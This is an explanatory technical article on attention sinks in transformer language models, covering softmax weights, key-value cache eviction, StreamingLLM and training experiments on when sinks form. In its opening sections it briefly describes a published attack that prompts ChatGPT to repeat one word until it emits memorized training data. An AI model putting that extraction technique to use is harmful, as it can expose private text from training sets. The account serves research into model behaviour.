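# Attention sinks and repeated-token divergence in transformer language models

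## How a transformer weighs earlier words and stores them

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation, and today's language models keep only the half of that design that writes text one piece at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, software picks one, and the model runs again on the lengthened text. The model draws on the earlier text through attention, which gives every earlier piece a weight. These weights partly follow relevance, but in most trained models a large share of the weight goes to the first piece of the text, whatever that piece is, and this piece is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines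 a sink as a piece that receives very high attention but carries very little information.

Two failures have led researchers to study the attention sink. The first appears when engineers save memory by letting a model keep only the most recent part of a long text. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that some models, including Meta's openly downloadable Llama-2, lose all fluency once the opening of the text is dropped. The second appears under repetition. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After several hundred repeats it wrote unrelated text, a small fraction of which matched its training data exactly. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) later traced this kind of breakdown to the sink as well, in *Interpreting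 the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. It is harder to say how much of each failure the sink explains, and addressing that question requires some technical background.

### Tokens and hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the list reaches its planned size. Vaswani and colleagues used an English-German list of about 37,000 tokens. Frequent words end up as one token, while rarer ones stay in pieces. In Llama-2, for example, "dust" is a single token, but "bites" splits into "bit" and "es". This difference matters because ChatGPT's repetition failure occurred only with words that are one token long.

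For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), and passes it through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the vector's path as a stream in which each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in. The vector at a given layer is the token's hidden state. It starts out the same for every occurrence of "bank", but as the layers add information from the surrounding text, the hidden state for a river bank becomes different from the one for a bank that makes loans. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the latest token into probabilities for the next token.

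Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately, and in the original design its formula is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2 .$$

The middle of this computation has 2,048 neurons. Each neuron multiplies the hidden state by its input weights to get one number, the activation, and sets it to zero if it is negative. It then adds that multiple of a fixed output vector to the hidden state. Llama-2 uses a variant in which a second product scales the first, but each neuron still adds a multiple of one fixed vector. A neuron with a very large activation can therefore make a few entries of the hidden state enormous, and the circuit that Yona and colleagues describe depends on such neurons.

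### Queries, keys, values and the softmax

In the attention part, the model multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors. The query represents the current token as it searches the context. The key represents a token as a candidate for that search, and the value is what the token passes on if it receives weight. To find how strongly token *i* attends to token *j*, the layer takes the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length $d_k$, because dot products of long vectors otherwise grow too large for training to go well:

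$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The middle formula is the softmax, which turns scores of any size into positive weights. The output is the weighted average of the values.

Suppose a token has three candidates with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

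The weights sum to one because each exponential is divided by the sum of them all. Most of the literature on sinks starts from this fact. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, even though such low scores would seem to indicate that nothing in the context matched the query. Softmax must still distribute the full weight when no token is relevant. Xiao and colleagues proposed that trained models handle this by sending the surplus weight to a token where it does little harm. This is arithmetically possible. If a fourth candidate with a score of 6 is added to the scores 2, 1 and 0, it takes 97% of the weight, leaving less than 3% for the other three together. If the fourth token's value vector is also close to zero, attention adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

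### The causal mask, heads and position

A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to it. During training the whole text is present at once, so the attention layer applies a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get zero weight. The fifth token, for example, can divide its attention weight only among tokens one to five.

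The mask lets the first token attend only to itself. Its attention weight is therefore one whatever the score, and the output of attention at every layer is its own value vector. Later text can't change its hidden states, so the same opening token has the same hidden states before a recipe as before a court judgment, and they carry no information about which one follows. The first token is also the only one that every other token can attend to. Xiao and colleagues think sinks form at the beginning because a token that is always available is the easiest one for training to turn into a sink for attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

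A layer carries out this computation several times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, so it produces its own pattern of weights. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, with vectors of length 64. Current models have far more. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the smallest model has 1,024 heads over 32 layers and the largest has 16,128 over 126 layers, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Heads differ in how much weight they give the sink, so researchers usually report the share of heads in which it appears. The survey by Su and colleagues cites a count in which the first token often had the highest weight in 98% of the heads of Llama and similar models.

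Apart from the mask, nothing described so far depends on word order. The original transformer added a pattern of sine and cosine waves to each token's vector to mark its position. Llama and many other recent models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates every query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and key depends on the difference between their angles, so the score reflects how far apart the two tokens are. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, and the values are not rotated. Position can therefore affect how much weight a token receives, but not directly what it passes on. Rotary encoding also gives the first token no explicit label, so a model that treats that token specially has to detect it indirectly and can make mistakes.

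### The key-value cache

When a model generates text, it uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens to process each new one. These never change, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from attending to later ones. The software therefore computes them once and keeps them in the key-value cache. For each new token, it computes one query, one key and one value per head, compares the query with the stored keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache.

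The memory needed to store keys and values grows with every token. The decoder of the original transformer has 6 layers of 8 heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 64 numbers each, which comes to 6,144 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 12 kilobytes per token, or 12 gigabytes for a text of a million tokens. This model is tiny by present standards, and larger models, with many more layers and heads, need correspondingly more memory.

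One way to save memory is to remove old tokens' keys and values from the cache, which is called eviction. Window attention keeps only the most recent tokens in the cache, so memory use stays constant however long the text becomes. But evicting a token also removes its term from the sum in the softmax's denominator, so the remaining weights rise to add up to one again. In the small example above, evicting the fourth token multiplies each of the other three weights by 37.

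Researchers mostly measure the damage with perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a given text. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2023) gives the usual definition, which is the *N*th root of 1/*P*, where *P* is the product of the probabilities that the model assigned to each of the *N* tokens that occurred.

$$\text{perplexity} = \left( p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N \right)^{-1/N}$$

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model guessing uniformly at random from 37,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 37,000. Xiao and colleagues found that the perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 rose from 5.40 with the first four tokens in the cache to 5,158 without them, which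 is close to total collapse. Perplexity is a narrow measure, though, because a model can predict the next token well even when it has lost everything in the text evicted from its cache.

### Where a text begins, and who it is for

Many models place a special token before every text, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which corresponds to no word. This token is usually the sink because it usually comes first. But *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that models without a BOS token also form a sink at the first position, so at least one mechanism must produce the sink without that token's learned vector.

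Documents vary in length, but training sequences have a fixed length, so developers join documents end to end and cut the resulting stream into equal chunks, a process called packing. A special token marks each boundary, either a BOS token before each document or an end-of-text token after it. According to Barbero and colleagues, one of the two is normally enough. Under a plain causal mask, a token can still attend across the boundary to an unrelated document in the same chunk, and some developers add a second mask to prevent this. Xiao and colleagues note that Llama-2's BOS tokens were added before the stream was cut. Most training chunks therefore began partway through a document, with a more or less random first token.

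Packing also trains the model to disregard everything before an end-of-text token and start a fresh document, because the text on either side is unrelated. Nasr and colleagues call this a "reset". OpenAI does not let users insert the token into ChatGPT, but the researchers suspected that a long run of one repeated word might accidentally have a similar effect.

Everything up to this point describes a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the first half of a news story, it outputs a plausible second half. A chat model is a base model trained further, on example instructions and on human ratings of its answers, to respond as an assistant. The surrounding software also wraps the user's words in markers for the speakers' turns, and the model's output begins only after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A user of a chat model therefore cannot simply supply the start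 of a document and have the model continue it from there. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in these experiments, is a chat model. A related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, follows instructions without the conversational format, which makes it closer to a base model.

### Counting memorized text

Further training does not erase what a model learned earlier, some of which it stores word for word. Nasr and colleagues call a string from the training data extractably memorized if someone without access to those data can write a prompt that makes the model output it exactly. They required at least 50 consecutive tokens, because any model will reproduce a common phrase such as "at the end of the day" without having memorized anything in particular. They chose this threshold by checking news articles written after the largest training sets had been compiled for accidental overlaps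 with those sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also required some variety in the string, which excludes long runs of spaces or lists of numbers.

The criterion is deliberately strict, so it gives few false positives but misses a good deal of copied text. A recited page with one wrong token in every forty would not count. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites earlier work that used the same 50-token threshold as the ChatGPT study and found that such copies made up about 1 to 5% of the output of models with around 1.5 billion parameters. Those models received no prompt, so a model can recite its training data without a repeated word to trigger it.

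## Removing the first tokens from the cache of Llama-2 and other models

A chatbot that runs all day produces more text than its cache can hold. Language models also predict badly once a text grows longer than their training sequences, which for Llama-2 are 4,096 tokens. Window attention is meant to solve both problems by keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache. Xiao and colleagues tested it by having the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 predict a 65,000-token book from PG-19, a standard collection of long books, with a cache of 1,024 tokens. The model's perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens in the cache, along with the 1,020 most recent ones, was enough to lower it to 5.40.

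On texts of 20,000 tokens, perplexity stays normal until the text fills the cache, then jumps as soon as the first tokens drop out.

Missing information from the deleted text is unlikely to explain why window attention fails, because another method in the same study works without that text. This method, recomputation, discards the cache at every step and runs the model afresh over the most recent tokens. It gives the model no more text than window attention does, and arguably less, because window attention keeps keys and values that the model computed while older text was still visible. Yet recomputation predicts about as well as the cache with four restored tokens. The difference is that the oldest token in a recomputed window has nothing before it, so it attends only to itself, as the first token of any text does, and can become a new sink.

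*Sliding Window Attention Training for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the failure of window attention partly to the lost sink and partly to lost information. It reports that the perplexity of Llama-2-7B with a window of 1,024 rises gradually as the text gets longer. But a sudden failure can look gradual if perplexity is averaged over the whole text, because a longer text has a larger share of its tokens after the breaking point. Lost information surely raises perplexity somewhat, but it can hardly explain a jump from 5 to 5,000, since recomputation loses the same text and the jump doesn't occur.

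### Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the first four tokens of the book matter for their content or their position by replacing them with four line breaks and keeping those in the cache. The model attended heavily to the line breaks too, and its perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original opening. Llama-2 therefore does not need the book's first words for their content, such as a title that helps it predict the rest.

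Su and colleagues list delimiters and words of weak meaning, alongside initial tokens, among those that become sinks in models of this kind, so four ordinary nouns would have made a harder test than four line breaks. The line breaks also stood at the start of the text when the model computed their keys and values. The result therefore doesn't show that moving the stored key and value of a line break from the middle of the book to the front of the cache would have the same effect.

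### Llama-2 and MPT collapse, Falcon and Pythia do not

Xiao and colleagues repeated the removal on four openly available models, this time over 400,000 tokens of PG-19. The cache held 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others. The table gives the perplexity for each number of initial tokens kept in the cache, with recent tokens filling the rest.

| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
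| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

The models divide text into tokens differently, so it is safer to compare each model's perplexity with its own baseline than with the other models' perplexities. Removing the first tokens multiplies perplexity by about 350 for Llama-2-7B, about 31 for MPT-7B, 1.8 for Pythia-12B, and 1.5 for Falcon-7B. Pythia-12B and Falcon-7B become noticeably worse but still work as language models.

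All four models do worse without their first tokens, by more than one would expect from losing a handful of tokens out of thousands, but only two collapse. Xiao and colleagues describe the failure as a general collapse, and later work often repeats this, but their table doesn't support that description for Falcon or Pythia.

The table also fits poorly with Xiao and colleagues' statement that keeping one or two initial tokens is not enough but keeping four is. The statement holds for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity falls from 11.88 with one token to 9.59 with four, but the other three models recover fully with one. Xiao and colleagues attribute the need for several tokens to the lack of a consistent first token in training, which is plausible for Llama-2.

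Xiao and colleagues don't explain why the damage varies so much between models. Position encoding doesn't account for it, because Llama-2, Falcon and Pythia all use rotary encoding. MPT uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. Size doesn't account for it either, since Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B are about equally large. The models may differ in how much attention they give the first token. In Llama-2-7B, the 4,096th token of a text often gives more than half of its attention to the first token in every layer except the lowest two. Xiao and colleagues don't report this measurement for Falcon or Pythia.

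In Llama-2, at least, removing the first tokens damages question answering as badly as the perplexity suggests. Xiao and colleagues joined the school science questions of the ARC benchmark into one continuous stream and gave it to the chat versions of the model with a cache of 1,024 tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version answered 91.3% of the easier questions correctly when it received them one at a time. Under window attention it answered only 0.1% correctly, far below chance for multiple-choice questions, because it no longer produced answers. With the first four tokens back in the cache, it scored 91.4%. The 7-billion-parameter version scored slightly higher under window attention, at 3.6%, so the larger model was no more resistant to the problem.

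### How losing the sink enlarges a head's output

Evicting the sink from the cache increases the weight that an attention head gives each remaining token. Suppose the sink has a score of 8 and each of 1,023 other tokens has a score of 0. The exponential of 8 is about 2,981 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the exponentials sum to about 4,004. The sink gets 2,981/4,004, or 74%, of the weight, and each other token gets about 0.025%. Without the sink, the sum drops to 1,023 and each remaining token gets about 0.098%, 3.9 times as much as before.

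*PeekKV* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing what to evict, derives the effect exactly for any scores. If the evicted token *s* had weight $\alpha_s$ and value vector $v_s$, the new weights and the change in the head's output $o$ are

$$\tilde\alpha_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_s}, \qquad \tilde o - o = \frac{\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_s}\,(o - v_s).$$

In the first formula, every remaining weight grows by the same factor, which depends only on the evicted token's weight. The factor is 3.9 for a weight of 74%, 10 for 90%, and 100 for 99%. In the second formula, the new output also depends on the evicted token's value vector. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the output keeps its direction and grows by the same factor as the weights. If the value vector equaled the head's output, eviction would leave that output unchanged.

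Removing the sink therefore most changes the heads that were contributing least. A head with 99% of its weight on a sink of near-zero value adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Without the sink, the same head adds a hundred times as much, all of it an average over tokens that matched its query poorly. The next layer then computes keys and values from a hidden state unlike any in training. These enter the cache, so later tokens attend to distorted entries, and after another thousand tokens every entry in the cache is distorted.

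These formulas also suggest why the effect could vary between models. If a model's heads put 30% of their weight on the first token, removing it would increase the other weights by a factor of only 1.4. Removing a sink whose value vector is far from zero would also change the output differently from removing one that contributes nothing. The perplexity table alone can't show whether these differences explain the variation, but measuring both quantities in Falcon and Llama-2 would test this directly.

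### StreamingLLM

Xiao and colleagues propose a remedy called StreamingLLM, which requires no retraining. It permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens. The rest of the cache is a rolling window, so when it is full, each new token replaces the oldest token other than those four.

The method also renumbers the tokens. Suppose the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, because tokens 4 and 5 have dropped out, and the model is now working on token 9. The software gives these eight tokens the positions 0 to 7, so the distance between the current token and the sink never exceeds the size of the cache. Without renumbering, that distance would keep growing, and after a million tokens it would be far beyond any distance that occurred in training.

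Under rotary encoding, renumbering a token changes the angle by which its key must be rotated. StreamingLLM therefore stores keys before rotation and rotates them at every step according to each token's current position in the cache. Values need no rotation. For MPT, which uses ALiBi, the software only has to compute the distance penalty from the new positions.

With this cache, perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in all four model families, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. StreamingLLM was up to 22 times faster per token than recomputing the window, the only other method with acceptable quality. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, two widely used packages for running models, have adopted StreamingLLM. According to *BellowsKV* (2026), nearly every later eviction method also always keeps a few sink tokens and a recent window.

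StreamingLLM doesn't give the model any memory of evicted text, because later text never changes the stored keys and values of the first four tokens. Xiao and colleagues tested this by asking a version of Llama-2-7B adapted to long contexts about a line that had appeared earlier. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, it answered 75% of questions correctly when the line was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. A cache of 16,384 tokens let it answer questions about lines further back, but accuracy had already fallen to 28.5% at 13,800 tokens, even though the line was still in the cache.

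In another test, keeping only the first four tokens did not make up for losing the rest of the prompt's opening. On questions about long stories, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 11.6 when StreamingLLM kept four initial and 3,496 recent tokens. A baseline that cut out the middle of each text, keeping 1,750 tokens at each end, scored 18.7. StreamingLLM reached 18.2 when it also kept 1,750 initial tokens, presumably because the opening of the prompt contained something the model needed to answer.

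In *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a model with a 2,048-token cache over a stream of 128,000 tokens and compared its final perplexity with its perplexity at 2,000 tokens. With no initial tokens kept in the cache, the final perplexity was 5.4 times the early value. With one it was 1.31 times, with four 1.04 times, and with eight 1.03 times. They also planted random facts in the stream and later asked about them with four possible answers. Recall was 97 to 98% while a fact was in the cache. Once the fact was two cache lengths back, recall was 26% with or without the initial tokens, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The paper describes the model only as a pretrained causal decoder, so one can't say why its perplexity rose more than Falcon's and so much less than Llama-2's.

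### Three small models trained with different sinks

If Llama-2 relies on several initial tokens because its training texts had no consistent first one, a model that always sees the same first token should need only that token. Xiao and colleagues trained three models of 160 million parameters from scratch to test this, using the code, training recipe and public text collection behind Pythia. The first used the ordinary softmax. In the second, which they call the zero sink, they added 1 to the denominator:

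$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights no longer have to sum to one. The formula has the same effect as adding a token with a key and value of zero, which always gets a score of 0 and adds nothing to the output. The third model kept the ordinary softmax, but every training text began with the same additional token, whose vector the model learned during training. A variant of this model used two such tokens. The table gives the perplexity on one PG-19 text with a cache of 1,024, again by number of initial tokens kept.

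| Training set-up | None | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| One learnable sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
| Two learnable sink tokens | 1,262 | 25.73 | 18.05 | 18.05 |

As predicted, a model trained with a learnable sink token needed only that token kept in the cache, and it did about as well as the ordinary model on standard benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues recommend training future models this way, but the gain is small because the ordinary model already had a perplexity of 18.49 with one token. The variant with two sink tokens needed both, so a model appears to use all the dedicated sinks it is trained with.

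With no initial tokens in the cache, the ordinary model got worse by a factor of only 1.5, while the model with a learnable sink token got worse by a factor of 69, even though both had the same size and training data. Training with a reliable sink made the model much more dependent on it, so the severity of the failure depends heavily on how developers train a model. Pythia-12B, which is 75 times larger than the ordinary model but shares most of its training recipe, got worse by a similar factor of 1.8. This suggests that the recipe explains the severity better than size does, though the evidence is thin, with a single training run for each set-up. A reliable sink doesn't explain why Llama-2 collapsed, because Llama-2 had no consistent first token in training.

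The zero sink is harder to interpret. The added 1 is part of the softmax formula, not the cache, so eviction should not remove it, but Xiao and colleagues don't say whether it stayed in place for the run without initial tokens. If it did, the model failed completely even though it could still put unneeded weight on the extra term. One possible reason is that this term has a fixed score of 0, so it takes a large share only when all the real tokens score far below that. For it to receive 74% of the weight among 1,023 real tokens, each of them would need a score of about −8. Giving one real token a high score may be easier to learn. The model evidently still learned to use its first tokens, so adding the term did not by itself remove the sink.

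### Newer models and longer tasks

In most later experiments, researchers assume that sink tokens are needed and test how well a model performs with a small cache that contains them. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) gave models of 1.3 to 72 billion parameters a window of only 64 tokens, including four initial tokens. Across six benchmarks of short knowledge and everyday reasoning tasks, the models kept 99% of their average score. QwQ-32B's scores with and without the window are identical to the decimal on all six benchmarks, which may mean that the window was not active in that run.

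These benchmarks only require the model to rate given answers. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to write out solutions to the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it solved 75.6% with full attention, 41.7% with a 512-token window, and none with the same 64-token window. On RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that require finding and combining items in a long text, it scored 98.6% with full attention and 22.7% with the 512-token window. The model remained fluent but could not use text that was no longer in its cache.

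Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SWAA*, tested a newer model with and without its first tokens. They asked the version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning before answering about chat histories of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. It answered 73.0% of questions correctly with full attention and 3.2% with a window of about 2,000 tokens. Keeping the first ten tokens along with the window raised this to 16.0%. Making the window four times larger instead helped almost as much, raising it to 13.2%. Accuracy recovered to 65.0% only when the researchers kept the first ten tokens, gave half of the layers full attention, and let the model attend to the whole text while writing its answer. Losing the sink is therefore a real but minor part of the damage on a task like this. On RULER's hardest search task, the score was zero with or without the first tokens.

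Some recent models hardly have an attention sink. *ValueDiff* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) measured the share of heads in which the first token gets more than 30% of the weight. It was 86 to 90% in Llama 3 models, but near zero in Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose attention layers work differently. On RULER texts of about 8,000 tokens with a cache of 2,048, StreamingLLM kept a similar share of the full score on all these models, about 40% on Llama 3 models, 42 to 43% on Qwen3.5 and 39% on GPT-OSS-20B. These results don't support Park and colleagues' suggestion that StreamingLLM does worse on models where the tokens it protects are no longer special.

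The missing text is the more likely limit in all of these cases. When Park and colleagues instead evicted the tokens whose value vectors were closest to the average, so that distinctive tokens stayed, the models kept 88 to 98% of their scores with the same amount of memory. Every method in the comparison kept the first token, however, so the study didn't test whether Qwen3.5 would run normally without it. The eviction formula gives some reason to think it would, because removing a token that has less than 30% of a head's weight raises the other weights by a factor of less than 1.43, and the first token has less than 30% in nearly all of that model's heads.

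### Sinks away from the start of the text

StreamingLLM protects a sink only if it is among the first few tokens, but sinks also occur elsewhere. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found that some have additional sinks, which form in the middle layers and behave differently from the one at the start. It does not establish how these sinks affect the text a model writes. A rolling window would evict such a sink like any other token. By the formula above, the harm would depend on the sink's weight and value, and could range from negligible to severe.

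The nearest evidence comes from quantization, which saves memory by storing keys and values with fewer digits instead of deleting them. A common precaution is to store those of the first few tokens at full precision. *KVSink* (Su, 2025) instead predicted which tokens would become sinks, at any position, and protected those. This preserved the sinks better than protecting a fixed number of initial tokens, and it lowered perplexity when added to an existing quantization method. Later sinks therefore matter to some extent, though rounding a token's key is much milder than removing it. Eviction methods that keep the tokens that have received the most attention should retain a strong sink at any position without identifying it as one.

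Without a causal mask, the first token is no longer the only one that every other token can attend to. In BERT, an older model in which every token attends to the whole text, Xiao and colleagues found the sink on the special token that marks the end of a passage. Diffusion language models, which also lack the mask, start from placeholder tokens and fill them in over many passes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites findings that their sinks often fall on placeholders or white space and move from one pass to the next, so a cache that always kept the first four tokens would often keep the wrong ones.

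## Training small models to see when the sink appears

Xiao and colleagues trained three small models and found that a change in training can move the sink and make a model more dependent on it. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained dozens of small models from scratch, usually changing one thing at a time, and counted how many attention heads developed a sink.

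### Counting the heads that have a sink

For each head, their measure averages the weight that token *k* receives from itself and from every later token in a text of *T* tokens. It then takes the share of heads in which this average exceeds a threshold ε. With *L* layers of *H* heads each, the two steps are

$$\bar\alpha_k^{\,l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{i,k}^{\,l,h}, \qquad \text{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{1}\!\left(\bar\alpha_k^{\,l,h} > \epsilon\right).$$

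For the first token, this share is the model's sink rate. Gu and colleagues set the threshold to 0.3 and tested their small models on 100 texts of 64 tokens, without a BOS token. They acknowledge that they had no principled basis for choosing this threshold, but it is well above the roughly 7% that the first token would get on average from a head that spread its attention evenly. The sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so rates from different studies are comparable only at the same length.

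The sink rate is 92% in Llama-2-7B, 99% in Llama-3-8B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. When the input is random tokens, the rates fall only to 90%, 91% and 70%, so the sink doesn't depend on meaningful text. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, has sinks, so it is reasonable to study them in small models.

### Training time, learning rate, weight decay and data

Gu and colleagues' standard model follows the Llama-2 design, with 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting the input and output vectors for tokens. It trained for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, or about four passes through a sample of 5 billion tokens. Its sink rate was 18.2%, or about 15 of its 80 heads. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and kept growing.

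The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a large effect on the sink rate. Doubling it raised the sink rate to 32.2%, and cutting it to a quarter lowered the sink rate to 2.9%. Slower progress explains only part of the difference. With four times as many steps, the slow model's sink rate rose to just 6.3%, even though its loss on unseen text (the logarithm of perplexity) was then lower than the standard model's, at 3.67 against 3.73. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks emerge once training has been effective, but here the model that predicted text better had far fewer sinks.

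Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, encourages sinks up to a point. The sink rate was 15.2% without it, 18.2% at the standard strength of 0.1 and 41.1% at 0.5. At a strength of 5 the sink vanished, but that model had hardly learned to predict text. Batch size made no clear difference, with rates between 16.2% and 18.2% for four sizes. Gu and colleagues report a single figure for each set-up, so differences of one or two percentage points probably mean little.

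The amount of data mattered too. Models that trained for the same number of steps on only 50 or 100 million different tokens had sink rates that stayed below 1%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data itself and not to overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training texts and gets worse on others. But these models began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, just when the sink normally appears, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations well. Finished models had similar sink rates when reading text from each of the 17 sources in the Pile, the public collection used for training, which range from computer code to court opinions.

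### Moving the sink to another token

When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink rate rose to 27.0%. When they randomized the first two tokens, the sink moved to the second, which had a sink rate of 14.1%, compared with 2.0% for the first. Putting the same token in every training text had a much stronger effect. When that token came first, 74.1% of heads had a sink on it. When it came second or third, about 69% did, and no heads had a sink on the first token.

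*What Makes Position Zero Special?* suggests why a fixed first token helps the sink form. At the first position, the model has only one token to predict the next from. If that token is always BOS, the best prediction is always the same, and the model soon learns it. If the first token varies, the model has to learn a different prediction for each one, and those updates keep interfering with the ones that build the sink.

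The sink's position also depends on which tokens the model must predict. Ordinary training never requires a prediction of the first token, because nothing comes before it. Gu and colleagues trained another model that didn't have to predict any of the first five tokens. It still formed one sink, but the sink could fall on any of those five.

They also trained models with window attention. The sink formed on the first token of the whole text, and typically not on the oldest token in each later window. This fits the finding that when a sink is evicted from the cache, the oldest remaining token doesn't become the new sink. Small windows prevented the sink from forming.

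Position encoding had no influence on whether a sink appeared. The sink rate was 18.2% with rotary encoding, 20.8% with ALiBi, 32.7% with the original sine and cosine waves, and 20.4% with no position encoding at all. The causal mask alone evidently lets a model tell the first token from the rest.

### The sink as a bias in the keys

Gu and colleagues interpret the sink as a bias, meaning a constant that a model adds regardless of its input. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's hidden state becomes far larger than any other after the first few layers, yet its key and value vectors are shorter than average. The attention score is based on the dot product of a query and a key, which depends on the angle between them as well as their lengths. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so it gets a high score from almost all of them despite being short.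 Because its value is also short, the attention it receives adds little to the output.

If this is right, a model that has such a constant from the start shouldn't need to turn its first token into one. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding learnable keys or values to every head. The table compares these models with the standard model and with a model that begins every text with a learnable sink token.

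| Addition | Heads with a sink on the addition | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% |
| Learnable sink token | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Learnable key and value | 72.8% | 0.0% |
| Learnable key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Learnable value only | – | 17.5% |

All five models predicted text about equally well. The key with a value of zero completely replaced the first token as the sink, although it can't pass on any information. When Gu and colleagues replaced the zero value with larger and larger fixed values, the sink returned to the first token. A sink therefore seems to need a key that matches most queries and a value that adds little to the output.

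Xiao and colleagues' zero sink had a fixed score of 0. A learnable key can score much higher, which may be why it displaced the first token as the sink and the zero sink didn't. The learnable key was also a sink in four times as many heads as the first token was in the standard model. Heads seem to use a sink more when it is built into the model than when an ordinary token becomes one during training.

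*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), from the Chinese developer MiniMax, reports that a learned sink replaced the first token less completely. MiniMax tested the kind of sink that OpenAI built into GPT-OSS, in which each head learns one extra score for the softmax instead of a whole key. This sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The replacement may have been less complete because a single learned score can't adapt to the query as a learned key can, but the model's size or its sparse attention might also explain it.

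### Attention without normalization

To test whether heads need a sink only because softmax weights must add up to one, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, which turns each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_{ij}}}.$$

A head can now give every token a weight near zero. The sink rate fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the model predicted text slightly better than before. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they added up to one again, the sink rate was 30.2%. This is the most informative comparison in the study, because only the division differs between the two sigmoid models. (To measure sinks in the model without normalization, they rescaled its weights afterwards.)

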